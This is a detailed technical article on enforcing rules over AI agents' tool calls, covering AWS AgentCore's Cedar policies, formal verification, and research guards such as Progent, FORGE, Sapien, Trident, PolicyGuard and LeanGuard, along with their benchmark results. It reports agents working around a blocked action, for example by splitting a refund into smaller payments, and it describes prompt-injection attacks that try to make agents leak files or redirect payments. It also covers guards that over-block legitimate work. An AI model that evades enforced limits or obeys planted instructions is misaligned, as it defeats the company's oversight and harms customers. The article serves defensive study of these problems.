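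An administrator can put either a single rule or the whole set of rules attached to a gateway in log-only mode. The setting for the whole set takes precedence, so when it is log-only, even a rule marked as active can't block a call. If someone forgets to change that setting after testing, the logs will show denials while every call goes through.

### Drafting rules from plain language

Few people who understand a company's refund policy also write Cedar, so AWS offers a tool that uses a language model to translate English sentences into Cedar rules. Each sentence must specify who may do what, and under what conditions. According to AWS's guidance, "Allow processing refunds under $500" is incomplete because it doesn't specify who may process the refunds, and a rule can't require an amount to be "reasonable" because software can't test that.

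A newer version of the tool accepts whole documents and processes them in four steps, according to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The software first splits the document into individual rules, since one sentence often contains two requirements. It then sets aside rules that the gateway can't enforce. It translates the others, using the names and arguments of the agent's tools. Finally, a compiler checks that each translation is well formed and refers only to things that exist. If a translation fails, the software returns the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

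The unenforceable rules are removed before translation because a model asked to translate one might produce a rule that passes every check but enforces something else. AWS gives examples from a bank. An instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest doesn't describe any particular call. An instruction to redact Social Security numbers from a note would require the gateway to change a call, when it can only permit or deny one. A ban on wire transfers at certain times can't be enforced if it depends on a calendar of weekends and bank holidays, which the language doesn't have. The retailer's handbook would contain similar rules. For example, "Be flexible with loyal customers" would have to stay in the prompt or be left to the staff.

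### Checking the rules by automated reasoning

Testing a set of rules with sample requests finds only the errors that those samples trigger. Cedar's designers left out loops and stored state, so software can check the rules for every possible request at once. The software translates the rules into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests they allow. A program called a solver then searches for an allowed request with some unwanted property, or proves that there isn't one.

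*Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports that AWS engineers proved the translation correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. This guarantees that any property the analysis finds in the rules holds for all possible requests, and that at least one real request would cause any violation it reports.

Several of the errors it catches are simple mistakes. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds when the customer's tier is gold and platinum. The "and" should be "or", and because no customer has both tiers, the rule never permits anything. Another rule permits a discount when the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, which covers every order. Conflicts between rules are harder to spot because each rule looks sensible alone. For example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum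 customers. The second rule overrides the first, so the first has no effect.

The most deceptive example is an edit that looks stricter and permits more. A rule permits a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone adds a second condition to the exception, so that it now applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. There are more conditions than before, but they narrow the exception, and a narrower exception means a wider permission. With *q* as the quantity, the two versions allow:

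- before the edit: *q* ≥ 50, with no limited-edition products
- after the edit: the same orders, plus limited-edition orders with 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200

The new rule allows the discount on a limited-edition order of 73 items, which the old rule refused. The software finds such changes by comparing what the old and new rule sets allow, separately for each tool. It classifies the new set as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each set allows something the other doesn't). Here it reports that the discount rules have become more permissive and the refund rules are unchanged.

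The comparison can also catch an edit that takes permissions away. In AWS's other example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three simpler ones, including one that forbids access to private photos. The new rules seem equivalent to the old one, but owners can no longer open their own private photos.

AgentCore runs these checks whenever someone adds or changes a rule directly. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that the analysis covers the new rule together with all existing ones. By default, AgentCore doesn't create the rule if the analysis returns any findings, but an administrator can tell it to ignore them.

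These checks can't establish that a rule matches what the company meant. AWS acknowledges this and leaves that judgment to whoever owns the original document. For example, its *Understanding Cedar policies* starts with a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" but then presents a rule that permits only amounts below $500. The rule permits some requests but not all, and it doesn't conflict with other rules, but it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The solver can't find the discrepancy because it checks only the rule, not the original requirement. Someone could write the requirement as a second formal rule and compare the two, but that second rule would also have to be correct.

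Units cause the same problem on a larger scale. If the refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 500 stops every refund of $5 or more. The retailer would notice that quickly, but it might miss the opposite mistake, where someone writes a forbid rule for amounts over 50,000 thinking the tool counts in cents when it counts in dollars. That rule is valid, but it would do nothing until a refund passed $50,000.

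A person who knows the company policy has to read the generated rules. To make this easier, AWS's tool returns each rule next to the sentence it came from. AWS says its automatic checks significantly improve the rules' accuracy, but it publishes no error rate with that statement, so a company has little basis for deciding how carefully to review the rules.

### The case for enforcement outside the model, and its costs

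The main argument for a gateway is that its decisions don't depend on how the model reads its prompt. AWS also argues that a gateway makes the rules easier to administer. Checks inside each tool's code are also harder to defeat than instructions, but once a company has dozens of tools, it is hard to tell what all the checks allow together. A gateway keeps the rules in one place, where an auditor can read them and a solver can analyse them.

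These are good arguments for simple limits on values the tool actually uses, such as amounts. They are weaker for the age rule, because the gateway may be comparing the limit with a date the model made up.

A gateway also checks only the calls that pass through it, so one in front of PocketOS's approved tools would not have stopped the command its agent sent directly to Railway.

Someone has to keep the rules up to date. If the retailer extends its returns period to 120 days and updates the help page but not the access policy, the agent will tell customers they can have refunds that the gateway then blocks. Fixed rules also don't allow for judgment. A shop assistant might accept a broken grinder on day 92 because the customer had been in hospital, but the gateway will block the refund unless someone has written an exception. Experiments are needed to show whether this kind of enforcement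 makes agents better at completing their tasks, since blocking a wrong action doesn't tell the agent what to do instead.

An agent may keep trying after a rule blocks its tool call. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that can't refund $620 might refund $310 twice, and the retailer's two rules would allow both payments. If it can also issue store credit and no rule limits the amount, it could give the customer the whole $620 in one call.

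## Rules that depend on the task and on earlier steps

The retailer's two refund rules apply to every conversation. When a customer asks only how to return a gift, the agent has no reason to issue a refund, but the gateway would still let it refund $450 on a recent order. Rules that cover every task must permit whatever any of those tasks might need, so they are too broad for each one. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that can send money. Doing so is right when the user wants to refund someone who paid her last week, but it is theft if she has only asked for a summary of her inbox.

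A tool call that is normally harmless can also become harmful because of the agent's earlier steps. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, consider an agent that emails a summary to an outside address. The email is safe if the agent has read only a public document. It may be a leak if the agent has read both a confidential file and a stranger's document containing a planted instruction. The agent calls the same tool in both cases, so a gateway that judges each call alone can't reliably tell them apart.

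Researchers have built several systems whose rules depend on the task, the earlier steps or both. Like a gateway, all of these systems check tool calls in software outside the model.

### Drafting rules for a single request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the access policy for each request while the agent works. Its rules work much like Cedar's, and it likewise blocks any call that matches no rule.

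In their main example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks listed in a certain email:

1. Before the assistant reads anything, the model drafts rules from the request and the tool descriptions. They allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for three more tools, which read email, look up Slack details and post to Slack.
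3. A solver compares the proposed rules with the current ones. The new rules allow calls that the old ones refused, so it classes the update as an expansion, which needs approval.
4. The assistant looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to allow posts to that account only. The old rules already allowed everything that the new ones allow, so the solver classes this update as a narrowing and Progent applies it at once.
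5. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and explains why, and the assistant goes on to post the summary.

The planted instruction might also lead the model that drafts the rules to propose allowing the forwarding. The solver would classify that proposal as an expansion, and Progent would wait for approval.

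If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, an update from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing when *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*) and an expansion otherwise. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore counts as an expansion. Between approvals, the successive policies satisfy:

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's access can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion. The property holds even if the drafting model misbehaves, because the solver checks the rules regardless of why the model proposed them.

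The guarantee doesn't cover the first draft of the policy, since there is no earlier policy to compare it with. It also leaves every expansion of the policy to the approver. A company can set Progent to deny all expansions, approve them all, decide by tool or ask a person. If Progent approves them all, the guarantee no longer limits anything.

Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest. That suits an assistant working for its user, but the retailer's users are customers, and if one asked for a refund she wasn't owed, the model would draft rules that permit it. For such cases, Progent accepts fixed rules written by people, which take precedence over the drafted ones. The retailer would need to write its limit as a ban on refunds of $500 or more. If its rule instead permitted refunds below $500, as in the Cedar version, that rule would also take precedence, and the agent could again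 issue refunds in conversations unrelated to refunds.

### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. It plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads, then measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attacker succeeds. Agent Security Bench (ASB) does the same in ten other scenarios.

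When GPT-4o both acted as the agent and drafted the rules, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. On AgentDojo, the first draft of the rules accounted for most of the reduction, since 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the rules were not updated.

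These headline figures come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, meant to represent a careless user. Human review brought attack success on AgentDojo to 0%, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject a malicious address.

On AgentDojo, 6% of the updates were expansions that needed approval, but this share of updates doesn't measure how often Progent would interrupt a user. *Trident* (2026), which presents a competing system, retested Progent on AgentDojo with four other models and counted between 1.06 and 1.62 approval requests per attacked run. People who see many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

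The retest largely confirms Progent's results on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded between 0% and 4.6% of the time, depending on the model, when every update was approved. Progent reduced completion of ordinary tasks more clearly than in the original tests, by 3 to 7 percentage points with three of the models, though completion rose by 1 point with the fourth.

Progent did much worse on ReplanInject, a benchmark that *Trident* introduces. Its 45 tasks resemble "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", where the agent has to read untrusted text to find out what to do. Attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs when every update was approved. Progent's updates draw on tool results, so planted text can lead the model to propose wider rules, which an approver who accepts everything lets through. AgentDojo seldom tests this weakness because only 20 of its 97 tasks depend on what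 the agent reads. ReplanInject favours the kind of task Trident was designed for, but many office requests are of that kind.

AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming less effective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of them in the same tests without any defence, though 12.9% of the ReplanInject attacks succeeded against it. Against AgentDojo's attacks, Progent would therefore add less protection to a more recent model than the fall from 39.9% to 1.0% suggests.

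A model can also replace the solver. In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model plans the expected calls before the agent starts. The software allows unplanned calls that only read data. When an unplanned call would change data or contact someone, another model judges whether it fits the user's intent. With GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 30.7% to 1.4%, close to Progent's result. But if planted text fools the judging model, the agent can gain more access without anyone approving it.

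### Tracing what influenced an action

FORGE, a system built by Palumbo and colleagues, records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph and links it to any later event it may have influenced. A model's output may depend on anything in its prompt, so FORGE links every message in the prompt to that output. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the links backwards and checks what it finds against rules written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases.

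These are the rules for the leaked summary:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input, such as a stranger's document. The second marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event. Because this line refers to itself, the label passes along a chain of events of any length. The next two lines do the same for secret data. The last line blocks an action that sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted and secret data. An email that depends on only one kind goes through.

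A link means only that one event may have influenced another. FORGE can't determine whether the planted instruction affected what the model did, so it cautiously treats any exposure as influence. As written, the rule would block every refund confirmation the retailer emails, because the customer's message is untrusted input, her order record is confidential, and the email goes outside the company. The retailer would have to add an exception, perhaps for messages to the address on the order that contain only that order's details.

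In a small test with confidential files and an email tool, an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini sent a top-secret file to an attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. When FORGE enforced the rule, the agent leaked nothing in five trials and still completed the ordinary task each time.

The larger test on AgentDojo shows the drawbacks of such caution. Palumbo and colleagues started with a GPT-4o agent whose software repeated the user's request after each round of tool results, then added one of two sets of rules. The strict set blocks any consequential call once untrusted content has entered the prompt. The other can still allow a call at that point, because it checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from.

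| Set-up | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With FORGE, strict rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| With FORGE, rules on each action's source | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The more precise rules let the agent complete over half of the tasks that the strict rules blocked, with almost the same protection. They still reduce the share of tasks completed by 21 percentage points, which would be hard to accept in a customer-service agent.

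On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, FORGE instead raised average task completion across three models, from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. Different rules probably explain this. The τ²-bench rules encode the company policy that the agent is supposed to follow anyway, so a blocked call is usually a mistake that the agent can correct. The AgentDojo rules restrict actions based on where information came from, and some of those actions are part of the user's task.

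The checks are fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Blocked calls add more delay because the model has to try something else. In the confidential-files test, the average scenario took 5.3 seconds without FORGE and between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with it.

### Stopping the five $499 refunds

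FORGE's rules can also depend on running totals. Palumbo and colleagues describe a coding agent that must run a security scan on its changes. One rule adds up the size of all unscanned edits and blocks further editing once the total passes 1,000 lines.

The retailer can adapt this rule to the five refunds of $499, each of which passes the $500 limit. Let *S* be the total already refunded to a customer and *x* the amount of the next refund. If the retailer sets a cap of $1,000 per customer, the rule denies the refund when *S* + *x* > 1,000:

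| Refund | Already paid (*S*) | Total if allowed (*S* + *x*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $499 | Allowed |
| Second | $499 | $998 | Allowed |
| Third | $998 | $1,497 | Denied |
| Fourth | $998 | $1,497 | Denied |
| Fifth | $998 | $1,497 | Denied |

The retailer pays out $998 instead of $2,495. The total has to count only refunds that went through, or a few blocked attempts would use up an honest customer's allowance. This cap would not stop the agent from splitting a $620 refund into two $310 payments, because $620 is below $1,000. A second rule could keep the total refunded on each order below $500.

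FORGE works from the events of one session, so the customer could reset the total to zero by opening a new chat. To prevent that, the retailer would have to supply the earlier total from its payment system. Datalog also has no built-in support for time, so a cap of $1,000 a month would require extra work to track dates.

A record of earlier steps can also fix the rule on order age. The gateway took the order date from the refund call, where the model could enter the wrong date. A history rule can require that date to match the one the order system returned when the agent looked up the order. FORGE's rules for the τ²-bench shop similarly check payment methods against the order details the agent retrieved earlier.

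### Allowed sequences of calls

Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues published in October 2026, combines rules for one request with a memory of earlier steps. A model reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes a pattern of permitted calls. The pattern can require one call before another, allow a choice between calls, or let a call repeat. It can also compare a call's arguments with earlier results. For the user who wants to refund last week's payment, the assistant must first list her transactions. It may then send money only to someone on that list, and only the amount that person paid.

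For the broken grinder, the pattern might be:

look up order, then issue refund (same order, contains a coffee grinder, no more than she paid)

This would stop the agent from refunding the kettle by mistake, which the retailer's fixed rules could not do. It would also stop the five refunds, since the pattern contains only one. But Sapien doesn't check the request itself, so if the customer asked for $700, the model would write a pattern that allowed it. The retailer would still need its own limit.

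Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", can't be turned into a pattern in advance. For these, Sapien leaves a gap in the pattern and has the model fill it once the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can influence the new rules, but the user chose to rely on the list.

To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the rules permitted any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a per-task list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools, it ruled out 62% to 85%, compared with 22% to 35% for the lists. These figures can't be compared directly with Progent's 1.0%, because Progent's tests also credited Progent when the model ignored a planted instruction.

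With Sapien, the agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without it. Some of the failures were trivial mismatches. In one, the hotel was "London Luxury Hotel" in the request but "London Luxury" in the database, and the rule required an exact match. A rule that requires the words "coffee grinder" could fail the same way if the item were listed as "burr mill" in the order record.

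Delay may be a bigger obstacle. Each check against a fixed condition takes less than a millisecond, but writing the pattern took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model. That delay could be acceptable for an overnight job, but probably not for a customer waiting in a chat window.

### An outer limit and a narrower one for each task

Trident, from November 2026, splits the rules into layers. An administrator writes an outer limit that holds for every task. A model then writes a narrower limit for the current request, using only the request, the outer limit and the tool descriptions. A solver checks that the narrower limit fits inside the outer one before the agent reads any untrusted data.

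In *Trident*'s example, a manager forwards a caterer's invoice and a user asks the agent to deal with it. The outer limit allows payments of up to $5,000 to three suppliers, and the limit for this task allows one such payment. The account number must come from the company's supplier records, so an email announcing new bank details can't redirect the money. But no trusted record contains the amount, so the agent has to take it from the invoice. An attacker who altered the invoice could raise the amount to $5,000.

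Trident refuses a call outside the outer limit without prompting anyone for approval. If a call fits the outer limit but not the rules for the task, Trident generally prompts the user, who can approve that exact call once. With a limit of one refund per request, the second of the five $499 refunds would need approval. The retailer should give that decision to an employee, because Trident's design assumes a trusted user and a dishonest customer would approve her own refunds.

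Trident also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. A separate model with no permissions reads the text and answers narrow questions, such as whether an email contains an invoice. The software counts the information in these answers, with a yes or no counting as one bit. If the answers and the error messages together carry at most *b* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^*b* courses of action. This bound is loose in practice, because the median run on ReplanInject used at least 19 bits for answers alone, which allows more than 500,000 courses of action. *Trident* credits its results to the rules, the separation and user review rather than to this bound.

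On ReplanInject, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack. Attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs when every approval request was granted, and in none when the reviewer was assumed to reject every request showing the attacker's action. With real reviewers, the rate would fall between the two, and they would see about one request per run. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in at most 0.1% of runs even with every request granted. Each ReplanInject run cost between $0.10 and $0.24, and with GPT-4.1 Trident cost 3.8 times as much as Progent.

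### Who writes the rules and what the company must trust

The four systems place their trust in different people and software:

| System | Who writes the rules | What the company must trust | What the rules can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each request; people can add fixed rules | The user's request, the first draft and whoever approves expansions | Totals and other links between calls |
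| FORGE | People, before deployment, sometimes with a model translating | The rules, the labels for untrusted and secret data, and the record of events | Needs of a task that nobody foresaw; time limits without extra bookkeeping |
| Sapien | A model, for each request | The user's request and the model that writes the rules | Whether a text is faithful or harmless, which it leaves to a model |
| Trident | An administrator for the outer limit, a model for each task | The outer limit, the tools' descriptions of their data and whoever approves calls | Whether a claim in a document is true |

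Staff can read and test FORGE's rules before an agent uses them, but Progent and Sapien write new rules during the customer's conversation, when nobody has time to review them closely. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of the rules from their enforcement. The researchers built task rules into how an experimental type of language model generates text. No attack succeeded when the researchers supplied accurate rules, so any attack that succeeds with drafted rules points to a mistake in the draft.

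The company should set the outer limit on what a refund agent can do, since the person making the request may be trying to cheat. A model can then draft rules for the request that narrow the agent's access further. If the model drafts them badly, the agent may refuse a legitimate refund or have more access than it needs, but it still can't exceed the company's limit.

All four systems act on tool calls and leave the agent's answers largely unchecked. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text from Progent's scope. In the Sapien tests, 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo shared a single goal, which only required the agent to output a certain sentence.

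## Whether enforced rules help agents complete business tasks correctly

If a gateway blocks a refund to the wrong card, it prevents a mistake, but the agent still has to work out what was wrong and issue a correct refund. Researchers test whether agents can do this by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without a guard. A guard is any check that can block a tool call, whether it runs fixed code or a language model.

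### How τ²-bench scores an agent

Most of these experiments use τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline (50 tasks), a shop (114) and a telecoms company (114). For each task, the agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, who might ask to cancel a ticket or exchange an item. When the conversation ends, software checks whether the database matches the correct final state and whether any statements the task specifies about the outcome are true. The agent passes only if it meets all of these conditions.

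Some tasks require the agent to change the database, and others require it to refuse a request that breaks the policy. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 26 airline tasks of the first kind and 24 of the second. An agent that refused every request could therefore pass almost half of the airline tasks, so a guard can raise the overall score without helping any customer get what they are entitled to.

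Scoring by the final state also ignores how the agent reached it. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a booking and get an explicit yes before making it. An agent that skipped this step would still pass if it booked the right flight. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes the benchmark's successor, τ³-bench, because its checks don't establish that the agent followed every rule.

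Researchers usually run each task several times and report pass^k. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, its score for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* all succeeded. An agent that succeeds three times out of four scores 3/4 on pass^1, 3/6 on pass^2 and 0 on pass^4. Averaging over the tasks gives the overall score.

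An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt has an expected pass^4 of about 66%. If it instead always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^4 is 90%. Real agents fall between these patterns. Without a guard, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 64% of its attempts at the airline tasks. Its pass^4 would have been about 17% if every task had been equally hard, but it was 46%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

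### A second model that reads the conversation

*PolicyGuard*, from June 2026, starts by analyzing the airline's policy, in which 29 of the 43 requirements depend on what the customer and agent have said or what the agent has looked up. A booking call looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it, so a guard that checks only the call can't detect a booking made without the customer's agreement.

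PolicyGuard therefore has a second model read the conversation before any call that would change the database:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as booking a flight.
2. The second model receives the call, the conversation, the full company policy and a checklist for that tool, which another model drafted from the policy. It marks each item as met or not met. For facts such as a customer's identity, its instructions are to trust tool results over what the customer says.
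3. If it approves the call, the software runs it. Otherwise, the software blocks the call and sends the agent a short message about what is missing, for example that it has not yet offered travel insurance or asked for confirmation.
4. The agent continues the conversation and can try again.

The researchers compared PolicyGuard with no guard and with ToolGuard, a set of Python checks generated from the same policy. ToolGuard's checks can inspect a call's arguments and look up records, but in this test they did not receive the conversation. Kang and colleagues, who also developed PolicyGuard, write in their later paper that ToolGuard can use conversation history. PolicyGuard's second model was always the same as the agent's model, so any gain did not come from a stronger model correcting a weaker one.

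The table shows pass^4 for all the airline tasks, then the number of each kind that the agent completed in all four attempts:

| Agent's model | Guard | pass^4 | Refusals (of 24) | Changes (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 0.46 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 0.52 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.72 | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
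| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 0.78 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.48 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 0.44 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 0.60 | 24 | 6 |

PolicyGuard gave the best overall score with every model. Most of the gain came from refusals, where all three agents scored 24 out of 24. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent that completed more changes than before, with an increase of two.

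The second model needed to read the conversation. In a version without the checklist, GPT 5.4 completed the change task in none of 104 attempts when the researchers hid the conversation from the second model, and in 26% of attempts when they didn't. A separate check also worked better than asking GPT 5.4 to review its own calls against the same policy and checklist, which gave a pass^4 of 0.50.

PolicyGuard also makes mistakes. With Gemini, it rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because she had not answered with the single word "yes". The agent completed that task in one of four attempts with PolicyGuard, and in every attempt without a guard. In another case, PolicyGuard approved a payment because the agent had said a gift card would cover it. The card's balance was too low, and the database rejected the payment.

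The extra check cost only one or two cents per conversation but added 13 seconds to the average task with GPT 5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini. With the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the second model, the GPT 5.4 agent had almost no added delay and a pass^4 of 0.52, the same as with ToolGuard.

### Why the code-based guards lowered two scores

ToolGuard blocked between 71% and 79% of the changes that agents attempted, many of them legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed the most change tasks without a guard, but ToolGuard reduced that number from 13 to 5, while the model correctly refused only one more request. Gemini completed three fewer change tasks and also correctly refused one more request. GPT 5.4 reliably completed only five change tasks with or without ToolGuard, so its additional refusals raised its score.

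The agents also had trouble recovering after being blocked. ToolGuard returns a fixed error message, which often led them to retry with different arguments instead of completing the missing step. On change tasks, ToolGuard lengthened the average conversation by four to six messages, compared with two to four for PolicyGuard.

With ToolGuard, GPT 5.4's pass^4 rose because its results became more consistent, but its success rate on single attempts fell from 64% to 57.5%. ToolGuard also raised the weaker GPT 5.4-mini's overall pass^4 from 0.20 to 0.32, although the agent no longer completed any change task in all four attempts.

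Code-based rules don't necessarily obstruct agents. FORGE's rules also run as code, and they raised task completion for the same airline in FORGE's own tests. ToolGuard's checks were too strict for these tasks and gave the agent too little help after a block.

### How certain the differences are

With 50 tasks, one task changes pass^4 by 0.02. Gemini's drop from 0.48 to 0.44 with ToolGuard is a difference of two tasks and could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop is a difference of seven tasks. *PolicyGuard* includes no statistical test comparing ToolGuard with no guard.

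The paper compares PolicyGuard with using no guard. The gain of 0.12 for GPT 5.4 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.24, and the same gain for Gemini has an interval of 0.00 to 0.26. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers ran four more attempts per task and compared average success instead. It rose by 0.04 (0.005 to 0.075). Across all three models, PolicyGuard turned 20 failures on pass^4 into successes and 5 successes into failures, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003).

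For change tasks alone, the counts were 7 and 5 (*p* = 0.56). So the experiment is good evidence that PolicyGuard makes these agents refuse more reliably, but not that it helps them complete permitted changes. Outside the airline, the gains were tiny. GPT 5.4 completed one more of the 114 shop tasks in all four attempts, and one more of the 114 telecoms tasks.

### Feedback after a denial

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, looked more closely at what agents do after a block. LeanGuard checks each call against rules written in Lean, the same language that AWS engineers used for their proof about Cedar. Like Cedar, it denies any call that no rule permits, but it adds two conditions:

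allow(call) = (some permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no error occurs)

For a refund, the requirements might be that the customer owns the order and that she has confirmed the refund. Under the error condition, missing information, such as an order with no recorded status, leads to a denial. Rules can also refer to earlier steps, for example by requiring that the agent looked up the order first. LeanGuard reads facts such as the order's status from the database instead of relying on what the model writes.

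Sankar and colleagues proved that the software's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules, but not that the rules match the company policy. A model drafted the 45 rules for τ²-bench, and people corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the policy that can be enforced by checking tool calls.

The researchers ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, once on each of the 278 tasks. In one set-up, a blocked agent learned only that its call had not run. In another, the feedback also included the rule it had broken and a hint about what to do, such as ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

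| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed the database | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | None | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions later completed properly | None | 34 | 48 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the researchers counted violations with the same rules that LeanGuard enforces. Without a guard, forbidden changes occurred in only 28 of 1,390 conversations. This count leaves out changes made without the customer's consent, which the researchers couldn't check afterwards.

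Blocking actions without feedback reduced task completion by 3.8 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.007). With feedback, the loss was 1.8 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.21), as could the improvement from feedback (*p* = 0.13). The evidence that feedback helps agents recover from a block is stronger, since it raised the share of blocked actions that they later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1% (*p* = 0.02).

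That share is low partly because many denied calls had no corrected version. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by what the agent should have done:

| What the agent should have done | Denials |
|---|---|
| Used one of its own tools | 534 |
| Made no call, because the action was already done or not allowed | 344 |
| Completed an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Changed the call's arguments | 252 |
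| Obtained the customer's approval | 185 |

Software can sometimes find a correction for a call with wrong arguments. Sankar and colleagues' program tried small changes to the 252 calls and found a permitted version of 88, usually in about 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran the program after the conversations had ended, so they don't know whether these corrections would have helped agents complete more tasks. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction itself, and it completed 16 of those tasks.

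The overall loss came from the shop, where task completion fell by 7.9 points even with feedback. Completion rose by about 2.5 points for both the airline and the telecoms company. One shop rule lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 158 of the blocked calls broke that rule. This mismatch may explain some of the loss. A company could cause the same problem by making an access policy slightly stricter than the rules its staff follow.

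Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent on these tasks. It reduced task completion to 66.9% and didn't significantly change how often agents broke the rules. Progent was designed to stop attacks such as planted instructions, and it doesn't necessarily enforce business rules such as a returns policy.

### What a read-only agent can still do

The same researchers tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. They allowed the agent to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything. A direct attack puts the malicious instruction in the user's message, while an indirect attack puts it in material that the agent reads.

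| | No guard | Read-only, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The agent failed most ordinary tasks because they required changes. Of the 1,918 tasks that it completed only without the guard, 810 needed a change that the settings didn't allow, such as a booking or a trade. Another 992 were medical tasks in which LeanGuard had blocked the patient's registration, so the agent couldn't do anything that depended on it. Excluding the medical tasks, completion still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. In travel, finance and law, no direct attack succeeded, but the agent also completed no ordinary tasks.

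Read-only access works well for the telecoms tasks in DTap because they rarely require the agent to change anything. The agent completed about 75% of them both with and without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with it. The retailer could expect a similar result from an agent that only answers questions about returns, but an agent that issues refunds needs permission to change records.

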